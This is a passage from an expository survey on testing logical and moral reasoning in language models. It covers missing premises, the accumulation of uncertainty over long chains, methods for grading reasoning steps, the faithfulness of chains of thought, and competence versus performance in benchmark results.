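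Shapira and colleagues conclude that aligned models predict the behaviour that people endorse, while base models better predict bluffing and retaliation. This is plausible, but they use "normative" in two senses. In the longer games it means fair and cooperative, which people reward in training. In the single-round games they measured it by closeness to *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. These senses conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual betrayal is therefore the equilibrium, but most people would approve of cooperating.

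They also didn't measure whether the aligned models' errors in the longer games leaned towards fairness. Asking each model what the player will do and what the player should do would test this. If a model's predictions leaned towards its view of what the player should do, it would be making the same error as assuming that the guard locked the safe.

### A direct test

The missing benchmark could start from short arguments with and without the premise that connects the facts to the conclusion. In every version below, the facts are that a school can choose between two boilers and that the new one uses less gas.

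| Version | Added premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | None | The school ought to install the new boiler. | No |
| Bridge | The school ought to install whichever boiler uses less gas. | The school ought to install the new boiler. | Yes |
| Idle "ought" | The school ought to repair its roof. | The school ought to install the new boiler. | No |
| Factual gap | None | The new boiler is cheaper to run. | No |
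| Factual bridge | Whichever boiler uses less gas is cheaper to run. | The new boiler is cheaper to run. | Yes |

Including an "ought" in the premises that doesn't support the conclusion catches models that only check whether a normative word is present. The factual versions control for topic. A model that overlooks the gap in both the normative and the factual argument has trouble with missing premises generally, not specifically with deriving "ought" from "is". Some items should also have bridging premises that most people would reject, such as that the school ought to install whichever boiler uses *more* gas. GPT-4o scores lower on premises that defy common sense, which suggests that these items would be harder, although their logic is the same.

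The main question would be "What else, if anything, has to be true for the conclusion to follow?" An answer to a gap item would be correct if the premise it supplies makes the argument valid and is more general than "if the stated fact is true, so is the conclusion". For items this simple, a tester could translate the premise into logical notation and check validity mechanically, as Rabern and colleagues did for their benchmark, but people would have to judge whether the premise is general enough.

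Models have certainly read that you can't get an "ought" from an "is", and a model could recite this after every argument. The complete arguments expose that habit. Let *s* be the share of normative gap items for which the model supplies a working premise, and *r* the share of bridge items for which it wrongly says that something is missing. Then

score = *s* − *r*.

A model that flags every argument as missing a moral premise can't score above zero, because its *r* is 1, and a model that accepts every argument scores zero. A model that repairs 80% of the gaps and flags 10% of the complete arguments scores 0.7. Testers should publish both rates, and the same rates for the factual versions.

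The other errors need their own pairs of questions. Adding "and the Harrows are right about this" changes the answer about whistling indoors from no to yes, and adding "the guard did everything required of him last night" does the same for the question about the safe. For errors about what is common or natural, the office lunch question could be paired with one about a convention such as driving on the left, where what most people do really is a reason to do it. Promises, thick terms and Prior's "or" sentences belong in a separate set without a single answer key, where testers can look for combinations of answers that no theory allows.

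A model that identifies missing premises when asked may still not mention them in ordinary use, as Okumura found with causal caution. A final set of items could therefore ask for advice, some of it about eating deadly mushrooms and some about closing libraries. The best response to a mushroom question would simply tell the user not to eat it. For a library, the best response would point out that the saving is enough reason to close it only if the council values the money more than what the library does for the people who use it.

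## Long chains of reasoning

The arguments about the boiler and the library each take one step. A model that checks a contract or proves a theorem may write dozens of steps, using the conclusions of earlier steps as premises in later ones. Even if every step is valid, doubtful premises can make the final conclusion doubtful.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose an argument has 20 premises, each with a probability of 98%. If the premises are independent, the probability that they are all true is

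0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Often they aren't independent, and we may have no idea how they are related. *Adams's bound* still gives a guarantee. It takes its name from the logician Ernest Adams, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with proving it first, in 1966. Let U(A), the uncertainty of A, be the probability that A is false. The bound follows in two lines:

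1. A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, so U(conclusion) ≤ P(at least one premise is false).
2. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so P(at least one premise is false) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise *n*).

The 20 premises' chances of error add up to 20 × 0.02 = 0.40, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.60. The worst case arises when no two premises are ever false together. At the other extreme, the premises are either all true or all false, and the probability that they are all true is 0.98. With 50 premises at 98%, the lower bound is zero. The same arithmetic underlies the preface paradox.

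The conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. Many arguments don't need every premise. If an argument supports a doubtful claim in two ways, its conclusion is safer than the number of premises suggests. The encyclopedia gives an example with four premises, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and the conclusion "*p*, and either *q* or *r*". The uncertainties are 1/11 for *p*, 2/11 each for *q* and *r*, and 4/11 for *s*, which add up to 9/11. But the argument doesn't need *s*, and the conclusion is false only if *p* is false or *q* and *r* are both false. Its uncertainty is therefore at most 1/11 + 2/11 = 3/11.

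Adams's bound assumes that the steps are valid. If a grader isn't sure they are, the chance that each step is invalid adds to the total uncertainty in the same way. Ten steps that each have a 1% chance of being invalid would lower the guarantee from 0.60 to 0.50.

Mondorf and Plank describe more pessimistic theoretical work from 2023, which concluded that language models' early mistakes compound, so the chance of a right answer falls exponentially as the chain grows. This is less of a concern for a model that reviews its work. *ReasoningFlow* found that most wrong steps in reasoning models' chains never connect to the final answer.

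### Four ways to grade one argument

Consider this problem. A hall has 12 rows of 20 seats. A school has sold 225 tickets for a concert there, each for one person. The ten members of the choir have no tickets but will also need seats. Are there enough seats for everyone? A model answers as follows:

1. Twelve rows of 20 seats make 240 seats.
2. The school has sold 225 tickets, each for one person.
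3. So 225 people will need seats.
4. 240 − 225 = 15.
5. So 15 seats will be empty.
6. So there are enough seats for everyone.

The answer is right, since 235 people will fit into 240 seats, but step 3 leaves out the choir.

| Method | What the grader does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Compares "yes" with the answer key | Full marks |
| Step by step | Checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps | Step 3 fails and the rest pass |
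| First error | Reads on until a step fails | Step 3 |
| Reconstruction | Writes out the premise that step 3 needs | "Only people with tickets will need seats", which the problem contradicts |

Checking the final answer misses the flaw. A second version of the problem, with 20 people in the choir, would expose it, because the same reasoning still leads to yes when the right answer is no.

The other three methods catch the flaw only if the grader compares step 3 with the whole problem. A grader who checks only the sums will pass all six steps. Step-by-step grading also needs a rule for grading the steps after a mistake. Step 5 follows from the steps before it, but it is false, because only five seats will be empty. The solution scores 5 out of 6 if the grader asks whether each step follows from earlier ones, 4 if the grader asks whether each step is true, and 3 if every step that depends on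 a mistake counts as wrong. Locating the first error avoids this problem, because step 3 is the first error under all three rules. However, the grader then ignores everything after it, including any unrelated mistakes.

Reconstruction takes the most work and gives the most information. Stating the hidden premise shows why the step is wrong and how much the error matters. In this case, the conclusion still holds as long as the choir has no more than 15 members.

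Mondorf and Plank describe a 2023 method by Saparov and He that translates each step into formal logic and checks its *validity* (whether it follows logically), its *atomicity* (whether it applies only one rule) and its *utility* (whether it helps to reach the conclusion). Larger versions of GPT-3 wrote more steps that were valid and atomic, but many of these led in unhelpful directions, and the models struggled to recover.

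### How reliable are the graders?

A person or a model has to judge that step 3 is the first error, and both make mistakes. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) studies models as graders of mathematics. It measures the share of correct solutions in which the grader accepts every step and the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the faulty step. As in tests of single inferences, both measures are needed because a grader that accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

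The paper takes its test problems from ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, two benchmarks in which people marked the first error. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for hard mathematics problems. They judged 58% of the steps correct. Sonnet 4 had the lowest share of correct steps. Its share was still more than half, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

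Four fully correct solutions are more than we would expect if Sonnet 4's errors were independent. The solutions averaged just over nine steps, and if each step independently had a 58% chance of being right, fewer than 1% of nine-step solutions would be entirely right. Nearly 6% of Sonnet 4's were, so its errors must have clustered, as they would if some problems were much easier than others or if one mistake spoiled the steps that relied on it. All three models, which newer ones have since replaced, tended to make errors in the middle of a solution, after a few steps, so a grader who checked only the first few steps would miss many of them.

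Detecting an error in a solution is easier than finding the first wrong step. For *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a person checked 180 solutions that a GPT model had marked as faulty, and all 180 contained a wrong step. The person then read the step that the model had marked as the first error and looked for earlier errors. This check is limited because someone who already knows the model's verdict may be inclined to accept it. Two graders working separately would give better evidence.

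*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did use separate graders. They read 800 chains of reasoning about moral scenarios and checked each for missing steps, contradictions, invented details and general coherence. They agreed 96.6% of the time. When most chains are good, though, two careless graders who pass nearly everything will also agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

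κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.87, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. A κ of 0.87 is still high, but the graders were the researchers themselves, and they had intended the chains to be free of errors. Agreement may well be lower on messy chains.

Model graders have particular trouble with solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, like the one about the hall. Sun and colleagues found this with their spoiled solutions.

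### Rebuilding moral arguments

The hidden premise about the choir is easy to supply, but moral arguments are harder to reconstruct because people disagree about what their premises are. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve frontier models on arguments from encyclopedia articles about the moral theories of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Each question asked for either the conclusion or the premises of an argument and supplied the other part. A model compared the answers with a reference version of the argument and calculated an F1 score, the combination of precision and recall that Jin and colleagues used for Corr2Cause.

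The scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51 out of 1. All twelve models scored higher on finding premises than on finding conclusions, by 0.08 on average. Kierans and colleagues suspected that the models might be refusing to engage with theories they disagreed with, so they read Claude Opus 4.5's chains of thought. They found no refusals, but they found several ways a good answer could lose points.

The most obvious comes from the instructions. The prompt asked for every conclusion that the premises support, while the reference argument had only one. A model that lists four conclusions, including the right one, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 score is

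2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4.

That is about what the weakest model scored. Models also lost points by splitting a claim. For example, if the reference conclusion is that deception and promise-breaking are both wrong, a model that lists these as two conclusions may score zero, because neither matches the full reference conclusion.

In follow-up experiments with five models, Kierans and colleagues changed the prompts. Telling the models how many premises to find made the largest difference.

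| Model | F1, asked for all the premises | F1, told how many to find | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 | 0.177 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.604 | 0.143 |

Asking for only the most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200, since a model that gives one answer gets no credit if it is wrong. Briefly explaining what counts as an argument also helped most of the models.

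Better prompts reduced the shortfall but did not remove it. With the best prompt for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, up from an original average of 0.51, which closes about a third of the gap to a perfect score. But choosing each model's best prompt after seeing the results favours lucky runs, and a single improved prompt for all the models raised the average only to 0.58. Even that prompt stated how many premises the argument needed, which is part of what a model has to work out when reconstructing it.

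The rest of the gap is hard to interpret, because nobody has measured how well people do on the same questions. The model grader agreed only moderately with a human one (κ of about 0.52). A single model, Qwen3.7-Max, also generated all the reference arguments, which experts then screened, and some of them seem open to criticism. One concludes that pleasure isn't the only thing with value in itself. It has three premises about a machine that would give us a lifetime of pleasure cut off from reality:

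- If only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
- It isn't irrational to refuse it.
- Refusing is rational because friendship, knowledge and achievement have value in themselves, apart from the pleasure they bring.

The third premise alone is enough, because if friendship has value in itself apart from pleasure, then pleasure isn't the only thing that does. The first two premises also establish most of what the argument needs, since they imply that something besides pleasure and pain matters. A model that gave only the third premise would have given a valid argument but had a recall of one third.

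### Listing considerations and reaching a verdict

Similar grading problems have led to a dispute about MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has 10 to 30 marking criteria written by professional philosophers, such as whether a response identifies the people affected. Leading models met roughly 60% to 75% of the criteria, weighted by importance. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underrates them because the philosophers had to list everything relevant to a dilemma, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar had models write marking criteria too, and measured how many of the philosophers' points these covered.

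| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its criteria (%) | Score for its own analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

This is good evidence that the models can name the relevant considerations. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either listing moral considerations is easy or the model that judged the lists graded them leniently. Comparing the philosophers' criteria with a model's list for a different dilemma could help test this. If the mismatched list also covered most of the points, the measure would be giving credit for generic advice.

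Zhu and Lazar also object to the criteria. MoReBench's instructions told the philosophers to write criteria that most good responses would meet, but many of the criteria demanded a particular line of argument or combined several requirements. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of them to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The complaint seems fair, but the higher scores are weaker evidence of ability, because more general criteria are easier to meet. Under the rewritten criteria, for example, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2.

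Neither set of criteria tests whether the considerations support the verdict. A response about the branch library could mention the saving, the readers and the nearest alternative, then recommend closure without basing the recommendation on any of them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checking for this would require testing the response's logic, which a list of criteria can't do. They also point out that there are no human-written analyses for comparison, so nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person's.

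### Did the chain produce the answer?

All these methods grade a chain as a written argument. They don't show whether the model reached its answer that way. Sometimes this doesn't matter, because mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* mentions that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. But it does matter to someone who wants to know why a model advised a bank to refuse a loan. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it gives the reasons that actually led to the answer, and *epiphenomenal* if it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The second term appears in the subtitle of *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026).

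Philosophers ask a similar question about people. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of a man who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet. If the memory had merely made him think of wet streets, as a song might make him think of a holiday, he wouldn't have inferred anything. Boghossian explains the difference with the *Taking Condition*: a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it because of that.

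What is it to "take" premises to support a conclusion? The obvious answer is that the thinker believes they support it. But that belief can't simply be one more premise, for a reason that Lewis Carroll gave in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two claims from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

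The Tortoise then refuses to accept (Z), that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles adds C to the premises. The Tortoise still won't accept Z, so Achilles asks it to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he has written over a thousand premises in his notebook, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion instead of adding another premise saying that it follows.

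A grader can also use this to decide when to stop reconstructing an argument. "Only people with tickets will need seats" belongs in the argument about the hall because it makes a claim about the concert that could be false. Adding "if steps 1 to 5 are true, then step 6 is true" would only start the Tortoise's regress.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reject Boghossian's requirement altogether. Young children and animals seem able to reason without the concept of support. It is also unclear what could make a belief about support rational other than another inference, which would need its own such belief. Treating the "taking" as an intuition instead of a belief avoids some of these problems but doesn't explain how the intuition leads to the conclusion. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, adds that the requirement can't account for all the knowledge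 we ordinarily think people gain by inference.

One argument for the Taking Condition is that it explains what is wrong with an invalid inference whose premises and conclusion are all true, like the one about ducks. On this account, the thinker wrongly takes the premises to support the conclusion. McHugh and Way have a simpler explanation, that inference is supposed to preserve truth and this one doesn't do so reliably. If they are right, a tester can fault a model's inference without first settling whether the model "takes" its premises to support its conclusion.

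In another of their examples, someone concludes from a horoscope that they will pass an exam while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about exams, which would be very odd. A tester could check for the same inconsistency by asking a model to draw a conclusion from some information and then asking whether the information supports it. A model that draws the conclusion and then answers no has contradicted itself in practice, whether or not the conclusion is correct.

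### Philosophy of inference and reasoning models

*"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applied this debate to reasoning models. According to its abstract, research on faithfulness looks mainly at how a model's answers change with its inputs and rarely says what reasoning is, while philosophers look at the internal connection between evidence and conclusion. The abstract says that philosophers risk making inference too intellectual, but it recommends their richer notion of inference to engineers who want models to monitor and adjust their own reasoning.

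In the abstract of his talk *Chains-of-Thought, Inner Speech, and Artificial Epistemic Agency* (2026), the philosopher Cameron Buckner compares chains of thought to the words people say to themselves while thinking. He argues that both need interpretation, so neither gives direct access to the reasons for a conclusion, though either may help steer the thinking that follows. He also sees important differences. People have feelings of certainty and doubt, and they change their habits of inference in lasting ways, which current models do much less well. He regards these differences more as targets for research than as limits in principle.

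Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model that imitates thinking out loud, tests the results and revises them is doing a form of reasoning, even if it lacks human understanding. They point out that a model can build further steps on its own text, and that writing intermediate steps lets such models solve problems they can't solve in a single step. For those problems, the chain must contribute to the answer. Other chains may not, since a model may write out six steps for a question it could have answered at once.

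### Changing a premise and watching the answer

Testers can check whether a chain of reasoning affects the answer by changing something and seeing what happens to it. Each row of the table shows one change to the problem about the hall.

| Change | Expected if the chain is faithful | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The school has sold 245 tickets instead of 225 | The answer becomes no | The chain cites the new figure, but the answer is still yes |
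| The prompt adds that the caretaker expects a shortage of seats | The answer stays yes, or the chain says that it relied on the caretaker | The answer becomes no, and the chain never mentions the caretaker |
| The tester changes step 3 to "235 people" and lets the model continue | The model finds five empty seats | The model still finds 15 |

An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret than one that changes. In the last row, a model given a wrong number might correct the mistake, which would show that it had read the chain carefully. The model may also have two routes to the same answer, like the freezer's mains supply and standby generator. If the answer stays the same when one route is removed, the model may still have been using that route before.

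Kierans and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind by removing the source passage from the questions about conclusions. The models' scores barely fell and often rose, with Gemini 3.1 Pro gaining between 0.13 and 0.27. The models had apparently learned these well-known arguments in training. If a model had written in its chain that it found the conclusion in the passage, that account would have been doubtful. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that deleting the causal structure from causal questions barely lowered the models' accuracy. Both studies show that models can answer without a stated premise, but neither compared the chains written with and without the deleted text, so they don't show how often chains misreport the premise's role.

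Nguyen and Salim's work on belief gives some evidence that the reasoning a model writes affects its answer. When the prompt forbade fact-checking, models were far more likely to confirm that users held the false beliefs they stated. But the instruction might have changed both the reasoning and the answers directly, without the reasoning affecting the answers. To separate these possibilities, a tester could leave the prompt alone, replace a sentence in the chain such as "the claim is false, so the answer is no" with "the user says they believe it", and let the model finish.

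## What a wrong answer shows about the model

When a model fails a test, people often conclude that it doesn't understand the concept behind the test. Suppose a tester describes queues of people to a model and asks each time whether Amy is standing in front of Dan. The model gets many of the answers wrong, and the tester concludes that it lacks the concept of being in front of something. Written out in full, the argument is:

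1. The model's answers disagree with the answer key.
2. The answer key is right.
3. The model interpreted the questions as the tester intended.
4. No other obstacle, such as an awkward answer format, kept the model from answering correctly.
5. A model that has the concept, interprets the questions as intended and meets no other obstacle will answer correctly.
6. So the model lacks the concept.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find a false premise. Even the first premise can be false, because turning a model's free text into a mark can go wrong. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, left out a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because their software failed on more than a fifth of its answers. If they had marked those answers wrong, the model would have seemed bad at logic.

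The disputes over modus ponens and free choice show that answer keys can be challenged too. A model that reads "Is it not correct...?" as an invitation to agree is answering a different question from the one the tester meant to ask. So is a model that checks whether a user's belief is true when it should only report the belief.

### Competence and performance

Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student who knows the subject may perform badly. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that researchers are quick to question a model's successes but tend to accept its failures as evidence that it lacks competence. They describe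 several obstacles that can prevent a competent model from performing well.

| Obstacle | Example | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The model has to say by number which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". | Compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. |
| Too little computation | The model has to answer a problem with many steps straight away. | Allow a longer chain of thought. |
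| Interference | A small network has learned a general method of addition, but answers it memorised earlier get in the way. | Look for the method inside the network. |
| Unequal preparation | People get instructions and practice, while models get only the question. | Give the models some worked examples. |

Preparing models for a task can reverse the result of a comparison with people. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

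Answer format matters most for base models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that a base model may be unable to answer a false-belief question in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating such probabilities as a model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. This distinction works well for grammar but less well for logic, because a valid conclusion can be unlikely text, as in the Golden Retriever example.

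Interference may also affect logic in full-sized models. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe evidence that a model can have a general mechanism for simple deductions, but that its knowledge of the world overrides this mechanism when the two conflict. Such a model would fail on premises that defy common sense even though it has the relevant logic.

These explanations could excuse any failure. Models did well on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which models do badly without a tool for running code. That reply is worth taking seriously because it can be tested. If counting is the problem, most of the errors should disappear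 when the tester numbers the letters of the scrambled alphabet.

### The same rule in longer queues

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) built a test that keeps the concept fixed while varying the obstacles. Their program puts between 4 and 1,024 people in a queue, describes each neighbouring pair in a sentence such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and shuffles the sentences. The model must compare the people at the two ends. A second version puts some of the sentences the other way round, as in "Bob is behind Amy". By their definition, a competent model gets both versions right, however long the queue is.

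With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered its accuracy on the original version, averaged over all lengths, from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered yes to 78% of the left-right questions, although yes was correct for only half, so nearly all its errors were incorrect yes answers.

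They also varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before it answered. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Up to 1,024 people, original | Up to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

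In queues of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes with high reasoning effort, so the errors it made without reasoning can't have come from lacking the concept. The results for 2,048 people are harder to explain because Jiang and Zhai changed how they presented those questions as well as the length, so length may not be the only cause. The questions also have a shortcut, because the person at either end of the queue appears in only one sentence. If Amy's only sentence is "Amy is in front of Bob", a model that finds it can work out that Amy is at the front. Much of the difficulty may therefore be in finding one sentence among 2,047.

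Jiang and Zhai say that their test can reveal a failure of competence, as they define it, but not its cause. Their definition is also stricter than the one we use for people. Hardly anyone could sort through 2,047 shuffled sentences without a mistake, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't know what "in front of" means. Buckner calls this double standard *anthropofabulation*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that it can lead researchers to demand near-perfect scores from models while ignoring people's mistakes.

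A more reasonable version of the fifth premise is that a model with the concept will *usually* answer correctly. Wrong answers are then evidence that a model lacks the concept, and their strength depends on how often a competent model would fail under the same conditions. Suppose a model gets 8 of 20 questions wrong, and a model without the concept would guess, getting each one wrong half the time. If a competent model would get 10% wrong, this result is about 340 times as likely from a model without the concept. But if the answer format makes even competent models get 40% wrong, the result is 1.5 times as likely from a model with the concept.

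### Right answers from memory

Correct answers can mislead too, because a model may have seen the questions in training, a problem known as *contamination*. A score can also come from patterns that have little to do with the subject of the test. Jiang and Zhai cite a study in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logic benchmarks when prompted to avoid logical reasoning.

Psychologists say that a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several ways to check this, such as seeing whether scores correlate with those on tests of similar abilities but not with those on unrelated tests. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models with high scores on established reasoning benchmarks had trouble with tasks in invented languages. It attributes this gap to poor construct validity, since the results suggest that some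 of the benchmarks didn't require the abilities they were supposed to test.

Testers usually guard against memorised answers by generating new questions. A program such as Jiang and Zhai's picks the names and their order at random, works out the answer and writes the question, so a model is very unlikely to have seen that question before. When models improve, the tester can generate longer queues instead of designing another benchmark.

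If a program that generates test questions builds a shortcut into all of them, generating new questions doesn't remove it, as Clarke and colleagues' causal questions showed. A tester can separate memorisation from the use of shortcuts by comparing scores on published questions, new questions from the same program, and new questions with a different structure. If all three sets are equally hard, a drop between the first two suggests memorisation, and a drop between the last two suggests shortcuts.

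Memorisation can also cause wrong answers, as it seemed to do with the well-known puzzles that researchers had made trivial. Such errors suggest that a model relied on memory when it should have reasoned, though it may still have been able to solve the easy version.

### Errors that people make too

Comparing models with people helps to test whether an error really indicates a missing concept. Consider this problem about a card game:

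- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

It doesn't follow, because John could have a queen and someone else a jack while Sally also has a king. But about 60% of people say it does. The *Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* ("erotetic" means "to do with questions") proposes that people treat the first sentence as raising a question with two possible answers. Sally's king matches part of one answer, so they keep that one and drop the other too soon.

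Richardson and colleagues, who work at Oxford, used the theory to generate problems that should mislead people. Their program modified familiar arguments and kept a problem only if the theory predicted that people would draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The team removed 17 of the first 400 problems because they didn't meet this condition, which left 383. They set the problems in stories about alchemy, newly discovered planets and similar subjects, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. Another model translated the replies into logical notation so that a program could check them. For each model, they calculated

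fallacy rate = wrong answers that match the theory's prediction / all wrong answers.

This rate tended to be higher for models with better Chatbot Arena ratings (rank correlation 0.36). However, accuracy averaged 40.6% and had almost no correlation with the ratings.

A correlation of 0.36 is moderate, and many models don't fit the trend. The flat accuracy is also weak evidence that better models are no better at logic in general, because the team chose only problems likely to mislead. In its published prompts, the team told the models to answer immediately, which left little room to reconsider. It counted any conclusion that follows from the premises as correct, even a repeated premise. It also seems to have accepted "nothing follows" as correct, so a model could score well by saying very little. Newer models have replaced all 38 models tested, so the study is better evidence of the kinds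 of errors models make than of how often current ones make them.

Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced the fallacies in most of the models, as it often does in people. It halved them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This counts against the idea that the models lack the concept of "or", since a model without the concept should make the mistake about as often in either order. Most people make this mistake too, and it is more plausible that they understand "or" but discard a possibility too early than that they don't understand the word.

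Models may make the mistake for a different reason than people do. They learn from text that people wrote, so they may have learned to imitate faulty arguments. Richardson and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism. The conclusion about Mary's ace is still wrong even if many people would agree with it, and a user who relies on it is misled.

### The logician's "if" and the ordinary speaker's

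Comparing models with people raises the question of which answers should count as correct. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) marked answers as correct when they matched how ordinary speakers understand "if". They tested 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Two of their questions are simplified below.

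| Mary's words | What else we know | Question | Expected answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50." | Nobody has mowed the lawn. | Did Paul get €50? | No | More than 88% |
| "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." | John isn't hungry. | Is there pizza in the oven? | Yes | 57% |

Most people take the sentence about Paul to mean that he gets the money *only* if he mows the lawn. Linguists call the sentence about John and the pizza a *biscuit conditional*. Its "if" marks when the information is useful, since the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

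Morosi and colleagues tested the models in late 2025. They report that twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the truth table for "if" and so tended to miss both expected answers. Eight others treated both sentences as "if and only if". One of these, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the expected answer to 97.2% of questions like the one about the lawn but only 16.7% of those like the one about pizza. Reasoning models did no better overall than other models.

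A logician would object to this answer key, because inferring that Paul got nothing is denying the antecedent, which Holliday and colleagues mark as a fallacy. The same answer could therefore be marked right in one study and wrong in the other. Mary could add "and he'll also get €50 if he washes the car" without contradicting herself, so her original words can't have ruled that out. Someone checking a contract needs to know what it guarantees, and could make an expensive mistake by adding conditions it doesn't state. The results also don't show that the twelve models use the material conditional, because denying the antecedent is invalid on Stalnaker's theory too.

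The argument for reading sentences as an ordinary speaker would is that people choose their words to be understood. If Paul asks whether Mary will pay him for leaving the lawn alone, a model that tells him her offer leaves this open has made no logical error, but it has missed what she meant. Most users want help with what someone meant, and they word their own questions expecting a model to read them the same way.

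The study's wording makes it hard to choose between the two standards. The full question about the lawn was "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?" A "no" could mean that Paul didn't get the money, or only that Mary's words don't show that he did. Full marks on the pizza questions wouldn't make a model humanlike, since 43% of the answers people gave differed from the expected ones.

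It would be better to ask about both standards directly: "Could Paul have got €50 without mowing the lawn and without making Mary's words false?" (yes) and "Should Paul expect Mary's €50 if he doesn't mow the lawn?" (no). A person who understands the offer can answer both correctly. A model that gives the same answer to both has missed either what the words guarantee or what Mary meant by them.

### Can a system without beliefs be irrational?

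Calling a model overconfident or irrational seems to assume that it has beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs, largely because they disagree about what a belief is. Hofweber and colleagues, who argued that standards of consistency don't apply to every model, add that even if a model has beliefs, it is unclear what would make one of them stronger than another.

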